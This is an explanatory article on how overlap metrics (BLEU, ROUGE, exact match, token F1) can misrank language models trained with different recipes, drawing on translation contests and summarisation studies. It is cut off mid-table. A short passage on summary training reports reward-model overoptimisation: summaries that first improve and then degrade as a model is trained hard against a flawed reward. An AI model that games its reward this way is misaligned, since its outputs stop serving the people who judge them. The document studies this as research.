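# How word-overlap metrics can misrank language models trained in different ways

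## How overlap scores work and how they could favour one training method

Language models write text by predicting one word after another. To find out whether a new model translates, summarises or answers questions better than an older one, researchers can ask people to rate the output of both. A cheaper way is to have a person write one good translation, summary or answer, called the reference, for each test input, and then count how many words the model's output shares with it. Scores computed from these shared words, or from shared word sequences, are called overlap metrics.

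An overlap metric is a substitute for human judgement, so it is useful only to the extent that it ranks systems as people would. This is harder to assume now that developers train models for the same task in different ways. A model trained to imitate a benchmark's references picks up their length and phrasing. A model trained to follow instructions, or to produce what human raters prefer, is less likely to match them and can lose points for a correct answer in other words. The metric may then rank the first model higher even when people judge the second better.

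### Why benchmarks use overlap scores

The classic case for overlap metrics comes from machine translation. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *BLEU*, described developers who wanted to check the effect of daily changes to their systems, while a human evaluation could take weeks or months and used labour that could not be reused. They based their metric, BLEU, on the idea that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one. In a second paper that year, Papineni (2002) wrote that developers need evaluation that is "cheap, fast, and good". Counting words is cheap and fast, and it is also repeatable, since the same output gets the same score on every run.

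Papineni and colleagues tested BLEU by comparing its scores with human ratings. Ten native speakers of English and ten native speakers of Chinese rated, from 1 to 5, English translations of the same Chinese sentences by three commercial systems and two human translators. BLEU's correlation with the ratings was 0.99 for the English speakers and 0.96 for the Chinese speakers, where 1 is a perfect linear relation. These correlations were calculated from only five data points, and the wide gap between the machines and the humans probably made a high correlation easier to reach. Still, BLEU also ranked the two closest machine systems in the same order as the raters.

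Oliva, Correia and colleagues later reviewed past validations of automatic metrics in *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (2025) and found that the metrics' correlation with human ratings varies by task and dataset and weakens among the best systems. Researchers still use overlap scores because they are easy to implement and quick to compute. *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?* (2026), which compares ways to adapt a model to customer support, uses ROUGE-1, an overlap metric for summaries, as its main metric on the grounds that a deterministic score treats every training strategy identically. *EmbGen* (2026), which concerns training on reassembled text corpora, reports three overlap metrics but emphasises an LLM judge (a large language model that grades another model's output), because word overlap and factual correctness do not match.

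### From shared words to a score

Question answering has the simplest scores. *SQuAD* (2016), a benchmark of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, used two that later benchmarks took over. Both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Naver's *Official evaluation script for v1.1 of the SQuAD dataset*, a copy of the scoring code, also turns everything into lower case and removes surplus spaces. After this normalisation, exact match for an output $o$ and a reference $r$ is

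$$\text{EM}(o,r) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } o \text{ and } r \text{ are identical} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Token F1 gives partial credit. Let $|o|$ and $|r|$ be the number of words in the output and the reference, and let $m$ be the number of words they share, where a repeated word counts only as often as it occurs in both. Then

$$P = \frac{m}{|o|}, \qquad R = \frac{m}{|r|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2m}{|o|+|r|}.$$

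$P$ is token precision, the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference. $R$ is token recall, the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The form on the right shows that once an answer contains the whole reference, $m$ cannot grow, so every further word lowers F1. If a question has several references, the scorer keeps the highest F1, then averages over questions.

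*Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) gives a typical example. Asked where the band One Direction is from, a model began its reply with "One Direction are from London, England". The reference answer was "London, England". Exact match is 0. Two of the sentence's six words match the reference, so precision is 1/3, recall is 1 and F1 is only 0.5, even though a reader would accept the answer.

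For summaries the usual family of metrics is ROUGE. It works on n-grams, sequences of $n$ consecutive words. If $m_n$ is the number of n-grams that output and reference share, then

$$\text{ROUGE-N recall} = \frac{m_n}{\text{n-grams in } r}, \qquad \text{ROUGE-N precision} = \frac{m_n}{\text{n-grams in } o},$$

and many papers report the F1 of the two. ROUGE-L replaces $m_n$ with the length of the longest common subsequence, the longest list of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed:

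$$\text{ROUGE-L recall} = \frac{\text{LCS}(o,r)}{|r|}, \qquad \text{ROUGE-L precision} = \frac{\text{LCS}(o,r)}{|o|}.$$

The choice between recall and F1 matters because making a summary longer can lower its F1 score but can only raise its recall or leave it unchanged.

Papineni and colleagues used two correct translations of the same sentence, "The cat is on the mat" and "There is a cat on the mat", which illustrate how these scores work. With the shorter one as the reference, five words match, so ROUGE-1 recall is 5/6, precision is 5/7 and F1 is 0.77. Only two word pairs match ("on the" and "the mat"), so ROUGE-2 F1 is 0.36. The longest common subsequence has four words ("cat on the mat"), so ROUGE-L F1 is 0.62. A human translator can therefore lose almost two thirds of the ROUGE-2 score by opening the sentence differently.

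BLEU computes the share of the output's n-grams that appear in any of the references, usually for each $n$ from 1 to 4. It then takes the geometric mean of these shares and multiplies it by a penalty if the output is shorter than the references.

### What three training recipes teach about length and wording

A training recipe is the data and objective developers use to train a model. The recipes relevant here usually start from a pretrained model, which has already learned to predict the next word in a very large body of general text.

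Fine-tuning continues the training on input–reference pairs from one task's dataset. For an input $x$ and a reference with words $r_1, r_2, \dots$, the training lowers the loss

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(r_t \mid x, r_1, \dots, r_{t-1}),$$

which means raising the probability that the model gives to each word of the reference in turn. Nothing in this objective separates the correct fact from the annotator's habits of phrasing, so the model learns both. In Natural Questions, a benchmark built from Google search queries, the reference answers average 2.16 words, and a model fine-tuned on them learns to answer in about two words.

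Instruction tuning keeps the same kind of objective but draws its data from several dozen to more than 1,800 tasks, each with a written instruction. The model learns to fit its answer to the request, and it picks up a default style from the demonstrations that may or may not match a given benchmark's. In the 2023 study of instruction-following models, Flan-T5, whose instruction data included the Natural Questions training set, scored 41.2 percent exact match on that benchmark. Alpaca, trained on demonstrations written by the language model GPT-3, scored 8.8 percent. Flan-T5 was the larger model, so style does not explain the whole gap.

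In preference training, people choose the better of two outputs. Developers usually train a reward model to predict these choices, then use reinforcement learning to move the language model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. The objective uses no reference text, so length and wording follow the raters' taste. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, cited earlier findings that people lean towards longer responses and that preference training may optimise length over quality. In their own sample from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two models' answers, a rule that always picked the longer answer agreed with the user 65.1 percent of the time. Developers of chat models such as InstructGPT and Llama 2 applied preference training on top of instruction tuning, so a comparison of the two methods rarely separates their effects.

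### A one-word reference

Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions with one-word reference answers. One question asks for the capital of Canada, and its reference is "Ottawa". System X, fine-tuned on such question-answer pairs, replies "Ottawa" and gets 60 questions right. System Y, a chat model, replies "The capital of Canada is Ottawa". It answers every question in that style and gets 70 right. Assume that wrong answers share no words with the reference.

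X's correct answers match their references exactly, so each scores 1 on every metric. Y's correct answers never match exactly. With the article dropped, "capital of Canada is Ottawa" has five words, one of which is in the reference, so precision is 1/5, recall is 1, and F1 is 2/(5+1), or 1/3. Over the 100 questions, Y's F1 scores add up to 70 × 1/3, or about 23 points.

| System | Correct answers | Exact match | Token F1 | Token recall |
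|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (short answers) | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Y (full sentences) | 70 | 0 | 23 | 70 |

Exact match and F1 both put X far ahead, and only token recall agrees with the count of correct answers. Even if Y answered all 100 questions correctly in five words each, its F1 would be 33, well short of X's 60. Y would also trail X with just one extra word per answer, because its F1 would be 70 × 2/3, or 47. Token recall is also flawed, because a reply that named both Ottawa and Toronto would score 1 too.

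### The argument in four premises

The Ottawa numbers are invented. For the same thing to happen on real benchmarks, four claims have to hold:

1. An overlap metric measures closeness to a particular wording, and a correct output in other words scores lower.
2. Training recipes shift the wording and length of a model's output in systematic ways.
3. The metric's error therefore differs from one recipe to another, and averaging over many test inputs does not remove it.
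4. A ranking that compares systems across recipes can therefore come out in the opposite order to human judgement.

The claim about closeness would be false if metrics gave every correct wording the same credit, but for single answers they do not. *SQuAD* reports that human answers reached only 77.0 percent exact match and 86.8 percent F1 when one answer per question was scored against the other human answers. Most mismatches came from inessential words, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough". Extra references reduce the problem. In the BLEU experiments, a human translator scored 0.26 against two references and 0.35 against four.

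A more serious objection is that closeness to one wording may track quality well enough. Papineni and colleagues found that their five systems kept the same order when they scored each news story against a single reference, picked at random from four. Chang and colleagues tested BLEU on open-ended chat, where one would expect it to fail, using references written by other language models. With five references per prompt, BLEU agreed with users' choices 74.2 percent of the time, against 76.7 percent for a reward model with 8 billion parameters. It did so partly because matching n-grams often contain the right figure or the requested format. But the result depends on the references. With a single reference from a weak model, agreement fell to 60.9 percent, lower than for a rule that always picks the longer answer.

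The claim that recipes shift wording would be wrong if models trained with different recipes answered the same prompts with similar length and vocabulary. An instruction to answer briefly might be enough to make their outputs that similar. The shift also need not go in the direction the Ottawa example suggests. In *Omni-Persona* (2026), a benchmark for personalised assistants, supervised fine-tuning left the wording of the base models largely unchanged. Reinforcement learning moved it closer to the references, and ROUGE-L rose by 9 to 10 points on the models from the Qwen family. Which model the metric favours therefore depends on how close each recipe's training data and rewards bring the model to the benchmark's references, and the recipe's name alone does not predict this.

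Everything turns on whether the errors cancel. Let $q_s$ be the average score that people give system $s$, put on the same scale as the metric, and write the metric's average score as

$$S_s = q_s + b_s,$$

where $b_s$ is the metric's average error for that system. Some of the error on single outputs is luck: one reference happens to use a model's favourite phrase, another does not. This part shrinks as the test set grows. Whatever follows from a consistent habit, such as answering in full sentences, stays. In the Ottawa example $b$ is 0 for X and about −47 for Y on F1, and a million more questions of the same kind would not change either number.

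Papineni and colleagues noted that a system that writes the fluent phrase "East Asian economy" loses points if every reference has "economy of East Asia". They argued that the effect cancels in comparisons because "all systems are treated similarly" and the references come from translators with different styles. The formula does treat all systems alike, but it may not err by the same amount on each. Equal error was a reasonable assumption when the systems under comparison wrote in broadly similar ways. Finding equal values of $b$ from human ratings of each recipe's outputs would refute the claim of unequal error. Some indirect evidence suggests that the errors are unequal. In *Omni-Persona*, the rank correlation between ROUGE-L and an LLM judge on individual answers averaged 0.70 after reinforcement learning, 0.63 for the base models and 0.62 after supervised fine-tuning, where 1 is perfect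 agreement. The differences are modest, and the judge is a model instead of people. Chang and colleagues found a stronger pattern for length. The further a reference's length was from that of the outputs, the less often BLEU agreed with users (a correlation of −0.78).

Unequal errors do not guarantee a reversal. If people prefer Y, the metric still puts X first only when

$$b_X - b_Y > q_Y - q_X > 0,$$

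that is, when the gap in error is larger than the gap in quality. For Ottawa the two gaps are 47 and 10. On a particular benchmark, the way to dismiss the worry is to show that the gap in quality is the larger one or that both gaps favour the same system. *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?* has an example of agreement. On its internal customer-support tasks, a fine-tuned version of the model Qwen3-8B scored 66.0 on ROUGE-1 against 45.8 for the unadapted model, and an LLM judge gave it 4.38 out of 5 against 3.51. On the public tasks the ROUGE-1 gap was 45.0 to 38.8 and the judge's was much narrower, 4.11 to 3.92, but the order was the same.

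### Agreement within a recipe and between recipes

Researchers usually defend a metric with a system-level correlation: they average the metric's scores for each system, average the human scores for the same systems, and correlate the two lists. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, write it for $N$ systems and $M$ inputs as

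$$r_{\text{SYS}} = \text{Corr}\left(\left\{\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j} x_i^j,\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j} z_i^j\right)\right\}_{i=1}^{N}\right),$$

where $x_i^j$ is the metric's score and $z_i^j$ the human score for system $i$ on input $j$. For the correlation they use Kendall's tau, which looks only at order. Take every possible pair of systems. Let $P$ be the number of pairs that metric and people put in the same order and $Q$ the number they put in opposite orders. Without ties,

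$$\tau = \frac{P-Q}{P+Q},$$

so identical rankings give 1 and opposite rankings give −1. (With ties, the denominator becomes $\sqrt{(P+Q+T)(P+Q+U)}$, where $T$ and $U$ count the pairs tied only in the metric and only in the human scores.)

Because tau pools all pairs, its value depends on which systems are in the sample. For example, a sample might contain nine fine-tuned systems and one preference-trained system that people like best. If the metric orders the nine perfectly but puts the tenth last, it gets all 36 pairs within the fine-tuned group right and all 9 pairs between training methods wrong. Tau is then (36 − 9)/45, or 0.6, which would seem respectable. With three systems of each kind and the same pattern of errors, there are 6 correct pairs and 9 wrong ones, and tau drops to −0.2. The metric is no worse in the second case, but a larger share of the pairs compare systems trained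 in different ways.

Something similar happened in question answering. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) compared exact match with human judgement for twelve systems on 301 questions. Ten were dedicated question-answering systems, and two were the preference-trained InstructGPT with different prompts. The rank correlation (tau) between exact match and human judgement, calculated from the published scores, is 0.66 for the ten dedicated systems and 0.23 for all twelve. Exact match puts 17 of the 20 pairs that compare a dedicated system with InstructGPT in the wrong order.

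Computing a separate correlation for each group can miss this kind of failure. *SummEval* (2020), a re-evaluation of summarisation metrics, computed correlations separately for extractive systems, which copy sentences from the source, and abstractive ones, which write new sentences. It found little difference for most metrics. This is some evidence that the metrics worked about equally well within each group, but they could still favour one group by a constant amount, since adding ten points to every abstractive system's score would leave both correlations unchanged.

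Pooling systems can also make a metric look more reliable than it is. In *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020), researchers repeatedly drew ten systems from 22 entries in an English–German translation contest. Whenever the draw included the most extreme outlier, every metric's linear (Pearson) correlation with human scores exceeded 0.97, regardless of how well the metric ranked the other nine.

Overlap scores are also limited in how well they rank models trained the same way. Deutsch and colleagues found that new summarisation systems beat earlier ones by an average of 0.5 ROUGE-1 points on a scale of 0 to 100. For pairs of systems at most 0.5 points apart, the rank correlation (tau) between ROUGE-1 and human judgement was 0.08 on one dataset and 0.0 on another, compared with 0.45 and 0.73 over all pairs. These are rough estimates, because few pairs are that close and the human ratings are noisy. Most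 of ROUGE's agreement with people came from pairs five to ten points apart.

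## Rule-based and statistical translation, 2005–2006

Two kinds of translation system competed in the mid-2000s. In a rule-based system, such as the commercial product Systran, people wrote the translation rules. A statistical system learned from millions of words of existing translations. The usual statistical design, called phrase-based, cut the input into short word sequences, translated each one and reordered the results. In 2006 Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, argued that a higher BLEU score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation, and that BLEU badly underrates some systems that are not purely statistical. They supported this with a theoretical argument about the number of different texts that can get the same score, and with two cases in which BLEU and human judges disagreed.

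### BLEU on a single sentence

Let $p_n$ be the share of the output's n-grams that match a reference, counted over the whole test set. A repeated n-gram counts no more often than it occurs in a single reference. These shares alone would favour a system that left out everything it might get wrong, which is the reason for the brevity penalty, BP. Let $c$ be the length of the output and $r$ the length of the references, using for each sentence the reference closest in length to the output. Then

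$$\text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1-r/c} & \text{if } c \le r, \end{cases} \qquad \text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot \exp\left(\frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4} \ln p_n\right).$$

Callison-Burch and colleagues worked with one sentence about a prisoner named Orejuela. The machine's version began "Appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane" and ended "which will to Miami, Florida". One of the four references began "Orejuela appeared calm while being escorted to the plane". With punctuation marks counted as words, the output has 18 words, and 15 of them match. The exceptions are "when", "taken" and a second comma. Of the 17 word pairs 10 match, of the 16 triples 5, and of the 15 four-word sequences 3. The closest reference also has 18 words, so the brevity penalty is $e^0 = 1$, and

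$$\text{BLEU} = \left(\frac{15}{18}\cdot\frac{10}{17}\cdot\frac{5}{16}\cdot\frac{3}{15}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.42.$$

Many papers multiply by 100 and would print this as 42.

The BLEU score reveals little about word order. If a sentence has $k$ words and $b$ of its adjacent word pairs match a reference, joining the words in each matching pair leaves $k-b$ blocks, here 18 − 10 = 8. An n-gram that crosses the boundary between two blocks contains a pair that no reference has, so it matches nothing. Shuffling the blocks therefore loses no matches and leaves the length unchanged, so none of the 8! = 40,320 orders scores below 0.42. One of them begins "which will he was, when taken appeared calm". The words "when" and "taken" also match nothing, so replacing them with "black" and "helicopters" would not lower the score. BLEU also weights all words equally, so the missing subject, Orejuela, lowers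 the score no more than a missing article would.

For some sentences from one of the best systems of 2005, the number of equivalent orders exceeded $10^{73}$. The number shrinks as a translation gets closer to a reference, because $b$ rises. No real system shuffles its output like this, and Callison-Burch and colleagues call the point theoretical. The calculation shows that two outputs with the same BLEU score can differ enormously in quality, but human ratings are needed to determine whether actual systems differ in this way.

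### The entry that people ranked first

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a yearly translation contest with both BLEU scores and human ratings. The 2005 Arabic–English test consisted of 100 newswire articles with four reference translations each. Two judges rated each sentence from 1 to 5 for fluency (how good the English was) and adequacy (how much of the reference's meaning it conveyed). The entry from a company called Linear B came first with the judges but sixth by BLEU. It scored 0.4300, behind five automatic systems that ranged from 0.4348 to Google's 0.5131 (NIST, 2005).

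English speakers who knew no Arabic helped write this entry, as Callison-Burch described in *Linear B System Description for the 2005 NIST MT Evaluation Exercise*. Some corrected the output of the University of Edinburgh's automatic system, while others picked translations of each phrase from a chart and edited the result. They could look up names on Google. NIST noted that the entry was "not directly comparable" with the others, since the helpers knew about events after the cut-off date for training data. Callison-Burch had entered it for his own company, so the main evidence against BLEU came from one of its critics, although the ratings came from NIST's evaluation.

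NIST's objection is a good reason not to give Linear B a prize, but it is a weaker defence of BLEU, which should give the better text the higher score no matter who wrote it. In one sentence, the reference said that the Iranian official Kharazi "would boycott the conference". Linear B had "will not attend the conference", and its two judges gave it 5 and 4 on both scales. The system ranked second by BLEU produced a garbled sentence that never mentions the boycott, and it got 3 and 2. Yet the two had similar numbers of matching n-grams. Linear B matched 24 single words, 19 two-word sequences, 15 three-word sequences and 12 four-word sequences, against 27, 20, 15 and 10 for the other system. Human editing did raise Linear B's BLEU score, which was about three points on the 100-point scale above the 0.3970 of Edinburgh's unedited system, but not enough to overtake systems whose output the judges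 liked less.

The case is limited evidence about training methods because the outlier was a human-aided system. It is useful because that system contrasts with the other six entries that Callison-Burch and colleagues compared. Those six were all phrase-based systems trained on the same parallel corpus, and most of their developers had made BLEU part of the training by searching for the settings that gave the highest score.

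Callison-Burch and colleagues measured agreement by $R^2$, the square of the linear (Pearson) correlation:

| Human rating | $R^2$ with BLEU, all seven entries | $R^2$ without Linear B |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | 0.14 | 0.87 |
| Fluency | 0.002 | 0.742 |

### Systran against statistical systems

The second case involved only automatic systems. Callison-Burch and colleagues trained a phrase-based French–English system on the Europarl corpus, which contained 14 to 15 million words per language from the proceedings of the European Parliament. They then trained smaller versions on parts of the corpus and kept one trained on 1/64 of the data because its BLEU score was slightly higher than Systran's. They computed BLEU on 2,000 sentences from the same corpus, and three judges rated 300 sentences from each system.

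Koehn (2006), in *Machine translation (I)*, an introductory course lecture, summarised the results in words. The full statistical system had high BLEU and high human ratings, and the small one had low BLEU and low ratings. Systran had the lowest BLEU but high ratings for adequacy and fluency. BLEU therefore ranked the small statistical system above Systran, the reverse of the human ranking, although the two systems were built in different ways. BLEU and the human raters agreed on the order of the two statistical systems, which differed only in the amount of training data.

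The statistical systems had an advantage in matching the references' wording because the test sentences came from the same proceedings as the training data. A few months later, *Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation between European Languages* (Koehn and Monz, 2006) reported a contest that makes it possible to separate this advantage from other factors. It used two test sets, one from the European Parliament and one of 1,064 sentences from newspaper-style editorials, with a single reference for each sentence. Participants and volunteers rated the output. Systran entered four of the six language directions and ranked as follows by average score.

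| Direction (number of systems) | Parliament: BLEU | Parliament: adequacy | Editorials: BLEU | Editorials: adequacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French–English (10) | 10 | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| German–English (10) | 10 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| English–French (7) | 7 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| English–German (7) | 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 |

On parliamentary text, Systran always had the lowest BLEU score, even below one statistical system that people rated far lower. For translation into French, Systran scored 25.1 and the six statistical systems scored between 31.4 and 31.9, although the judges placed Systran in the middle of the group. On the editorials, Systran scored about the same, at 25.3, while the statistical systems fell to between 22.8 and 23.7. This pattern would be expected if much of the statistical systems' lead came from having learned the parliament's phrasing.

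Koehn and Monz concluded that BLEU's bias towards statistical systems seemed less pronounced on the editorials. The bias was smaller there, but BLEU and the judges disagreed on more rankings. In the table's 30 pairings of Systran with a statistical system on each kind of text, average BLEU and adequacy scores disagreed on 6 for parliamentary text and 14 for the editorials. On parliamentary text the judges also preferred most of the statistical systems, so a large error in those systems' favour changed few rankings. On the editorials the judges rated Systran at or near the top, so a smaller error was enough to put it below systems they rated lower. The counts are approximate because many of the averages are close, and Koehn and Monz could use the human ratings to distinguish only about half of the pairs of systems.

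Familiar phrasing cannot be the whole explanation, since Systran's BLEU rank was still far below its adequacy rank for editorials translated into English. Koehn and Monz suspected that BLEU is very sensitive to exact word choice, where a judge would accept a synonym. Hovy (2007), in *Investigating Why BLEU Penalizes Non-Statistical Systems*, suggested two further possible reasons but did not test them separately. Statistical systems kept close to the word order of the input, while rule-based systems rearranged clauses in ways that could be correct but absent from the reference. Rule writers also prefer general wording that covers several similar inputs, and such wording matches a specific reference less often.

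Martindale (2012) later added a statistical step that corrected the output of a weak rule-based system. BLEU rose significantly, but human evaluators preferred the uncorrected output.

### Comparing only similar systems

The jump in $R^2$ when Linear B is left out led Callison-Burch and colleagues to suggest that BLEU may be valid only between sufficiently similar systems. They did not want to give it up, because it is cheap and makes some work possible that would otherwise not be. They listed three appropriate uses:

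- tracking broad, incremental changes to a single system
- comparing systems with similar translation strategies, such as one phrase-based system with another
- tuning a system's parameters, until a better metric exists

They advised against using BLEU to compare systems that use radically different strategies, to look for improvements that BLEU models poorly, or to track improvements that rarely occur in the test text. They thought other overlap metrics might have the same weakness to a greater or lesser degree. They also suggested revisiting earlier research, such as work on adding grammatical information to statistical systems, that had failed to raise BLEU but might still have improved the translations.

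The rule is sensible but hard to apply, because nobody defined "similar". The six automatic entries of 2005 shared a design, a training corpus and, for the most part, a tuning objective, and the paper does not establish which of these mattered. Systems cannot be defined as similar when BLEU ranks them as people do, because that would make the rule true by definition.

The evidence that BLEU works among similar systems is also thin. One misplaced entry is enough to show that BLEU can go wrong, but showing that it works requires a reliable correlation, and the figure of 0.87 comes from six points. It corresponds to a Pearson correlation of 0.93, with a standard 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.50 to 0.99. For all seven entries the correlation is 0.37, with an interval of about −0.53 to 0.88, which overlaps widely with the first.

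The French–English results on parliamentary text from Koehn and Monz allow a second test. $R^2$ between BLEU and adequacy, calculated from their published averages, is 0.45 for all ten systems and 0.94 without Systran, which resembles the 2005 pattern. But almost all of the agreement among the remaining nine comes from one system that was much worse than the rest by both measures. Without it, $R^2$ among the other eight is below 0.01. Those eight lie within 1.2 BLEU points of each other and mostly within the margin of error of the human ratings, so the result does not prove that BLEU is useless among them. Still, the 0.94 is almost no evidence of how well BLEU orders similar systems.

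*Tangled up in BLEU* found the same effect in the 2019 round of a large annual translation contest. Removing systems whose human scores were far from the rest lowered BLEU's Pearson correlation with human scores from 0.85 to 0.58 for English–Kazakh (9 of 11 systems left) and from 0.97 to 0.81 for English–German (20 of 22 left). An outlier can also lower the correlation. For Gujarati–English, removing one system raised it from 0.83 to 0.97.

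Their test for an outlier uses the human scores $s$ alone:

$$z = \frac{s - \text{median}(s)}{1.483 \cdot \text{median}\left(|s - \text{median}(s)|\right)},$$

and a system drops out if $z$ is above 2.5 or below −2.5. They left the metric's scores out of the test on purpose. A system that people rate highly and the metric rates low may look like an outlier on a graph, but it may also be the metric's mistake, and deleting it would delete the evidence. Linear B was a point of that kind. Leaving it out helps to explain why the 2005 correlation was low, but the 0.87 that results is not a fair estimate of BLEU's reliability.

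*Tangled up in BLEU* gives strong rule-based systems with low BLEU scores as a possible cause of the metric's weak correlation with human judgments of translation between English and German from 2006 to 2012. By 2019 most systems were neural networks and the correlations were generally high, but BLEU still often disagreed with people when two systems had similar scores. Across 1,362 pairs of systems, people judged one system better in half of the cases where BLEU found no significant difference. Where BLEU found a significant difference of up to three points, people saw no significant difference in more than half of the cases. The pattern of errors was the same when the comparison included only neural systems submitted by researchers.

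## Summaries trained on human preferences and on ROUGE

The translation systems of 2005 and 2006 differed in design, data and developers, so a wrong ranking could have several causes. Researchers at OpenAI later made a cleaner comparison using summarisation. They trained one copy of a pretrained language model to imitate human-written summaries and another to write summaries that people preferred, then compared the two copies by ROUGE and by human judgement.

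*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports two studies, and the better controlled one used Reddit posts. People who write long posts there often add a short summary marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"), and these summaries served as the references. The researchers kept 123,169 posts whose summaries had 24 to 48 tokens (words or pieces of words), to reduce the influence of length on the comparisons.

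### Learning from people's choices

They first fine-tuned a model on the Reddit references. Preference training then started from this model and had three steps, which they could repeat:

1. Labellers saw a post with two summaries and chose the better one. The summaries came from current and earlier models and from the references. The finished dataset held 64,832 such choices.
2. A reward model learned to predict the choices. For a post $x$, a chosen summary $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$, training lowered the loss $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$, where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. A lead of one point corresponds to a predicted 73 percent chance that people choose that summary.
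3. Reinforcement learning moved the summarising model towards summaries with a high reward.

The reward in the third step was

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_0$ the fine-tuned model it started from. The second term lowers the reward for summaries that the fine-tuned model would have been unlikely to write. Without it, the model could drift towards odd texts that the reward model had never seen and might overrate.

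The main test was how often labellers chose a model's summary over the reference. They chose summaries from a preference-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a fine-tuned model ten times its size. Labellers also rated summaries on a scale from 1 to 7. They gave the top score to 45 percent of the summaries from a preference-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters, 20 percent of those from the fine-tuned model of the same size, and 23 percent of the references.

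Part of this advantage came from length, because the preference-trained models wrote longer summaries. Stiennon and colleagues estimated how much by fitting a logistic regression that predicted the labellers' choices from the models that wrote the two summaries and the logarithm of the ratio of the summaries' lengths. Setting that logarithm to zero gives the predicted choice between summaries of equal length. This correction removed about a third of the gap between the two 6.7-billion-parameter models. The preference-trained model still beat the references about 65 percent of the time, about five points less than before.

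### ROUGE scores of the same models

The order was reversed under ROUGE. The preference-trained models scored slightly lower than the fine-tuned ones when every model always picked its most likely next word, as in the human comparison. When the models chose their words with more randomness, the preference-trained ones scored higher.

One published example shows how a better summary can score lower. A man asks for tips before a date at the beach. His own summary, the reference, ends "What to bring with me, what to do?" The fine-tuned model ended almost the same way, with "What should I bring, what should we do?" The preference-trained model wrote "Would like some tips on what to do and bring", and mentioned that this was his first ever date, that they would cycle there and that he was nervous, all of which the fine-tuned summary leaves out. Each summary shares 11 words with the 21-word reference,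 but the preference-trained one has 28 words against 25, so its ROUGE-1 F1 is 0.45 against 0.48. The gap is wider on ROUGE-L, which takes word order into account. The longest common subsequence has 8 words for the preference-trained summary and 10 for the fine-tuned one, which gives an F1 of 0.33 against 0.43.

Stiennon and colleagues also had their models summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. ROUGE scores and human ratings both put the preference-trained Reddit model above the fine-tuned Reddit model on news. A third model, fine-tuned on the news references, had a much higher ROUGE score than either. Raters put it only slightly ahead of the preference-trained model, at 5.40 against 5.25 out of 7, although its summaries averaged 300 characters and the preference-trained model's averaged 175. Both measures ranked the three models in the same order, but someone who saw only the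 ROUGE scores would have expected a far larger difference in quality between the top two.

The researchers then measured how often the summary a labeller preferred also had the higher ROUGE score. Both summaries in each pair came from the same model, so differences between models could not affect the result. Random guessing would match the labeller 50 percent of the time.

| Source of both summaries | ROUGE | Longer summary | Reward model (6.7 billion) | Another labeller |
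|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, 1.3 billion | 57.7% | 54.4% | 70.8% | 68.6% |
| Fine-tuned, 6.7 billion | 56.9% | 56.9% | 69.7% | 70.8% |
| Preference-trained, 6.7 billion | 49.9% | 55.8% | 62.3% | 60.4% |

On the fine-tuned models' summaries, ROUGE did little or no better than a rule that picks the longer text, and on the preference-trained model's summaries it did no better than chance. Labellers also agreed less with each other on these last pairs, which suggests they were harder to judge. But the reward model still agreed with labellers 62 percent of the time, so the summaries did differ in ways that could be detected. The pattern may not hold for every task. In *Omni-Persona*, the benchmark for personalised assistants, ROUGE-L matched an LLM judge most closely after reinforcement learning, which there had moved the wording towards the references.

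### Choosing summaries by ROUGE

A metric can also serve as a training target, and a flaw that matters little in evaluation may matter more once the metric shapes a model's output. Stiennon and colleagues tested this by selecting summaries instead of training a model on the metric. Their fine-tuned 1.3-billion-parameter model wrote up to 2,048 summaries of a post, and labellers compared the one with the highest ROUGE score with the reference. They repeated the test with their reward models in place of ROUGE. As the number of candidates grew, the quality of the summaries selected by ROUGE peaked earlier and at a much lower level than with any of the reward models, and then fell faster.

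The low peak is not surprising, because a summary with a perfect ROUGE-L score is identical to the reference. Labellers comparing the two could only be indifferent, which corresponds to a preference rate of 50 percent, while preference-trained models reached 61 percent and more. ROUGE can therefore reward a model for coming closer to the references, but not for surpassing them.

Reward models can become unreliable too. When the researchers weakened the penalty term and trained hard against an early reward model, the summaries first improved and then got worse, until the reward model's predictions tended to be the opposite of people's choices. The reward models were also biased towards longer summaries. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model picked the improved version about two thirds of the time, while other people picked it about three quarters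 of the time.

### Labellers who rewarded copying

A year earlier, an overlapping team had found a much larger disagreement between ROUGE and people. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned GPT-2, an older model with 774 million parameters, using 60,000 human choices in which labellers picked the best of four summaries. The table gives each system's average of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L, and how often labellers preferred the preference-trained model to each of the others.

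| System | ROUGE, Reddit | ROUGE, news | Lost to preference-trained, Reddit | Lost to preference-trained, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference-trained | 11.2 | 28.7 | – | – |
| Fine-tuned | 11.9 | 31.1 | 97% | 80% |
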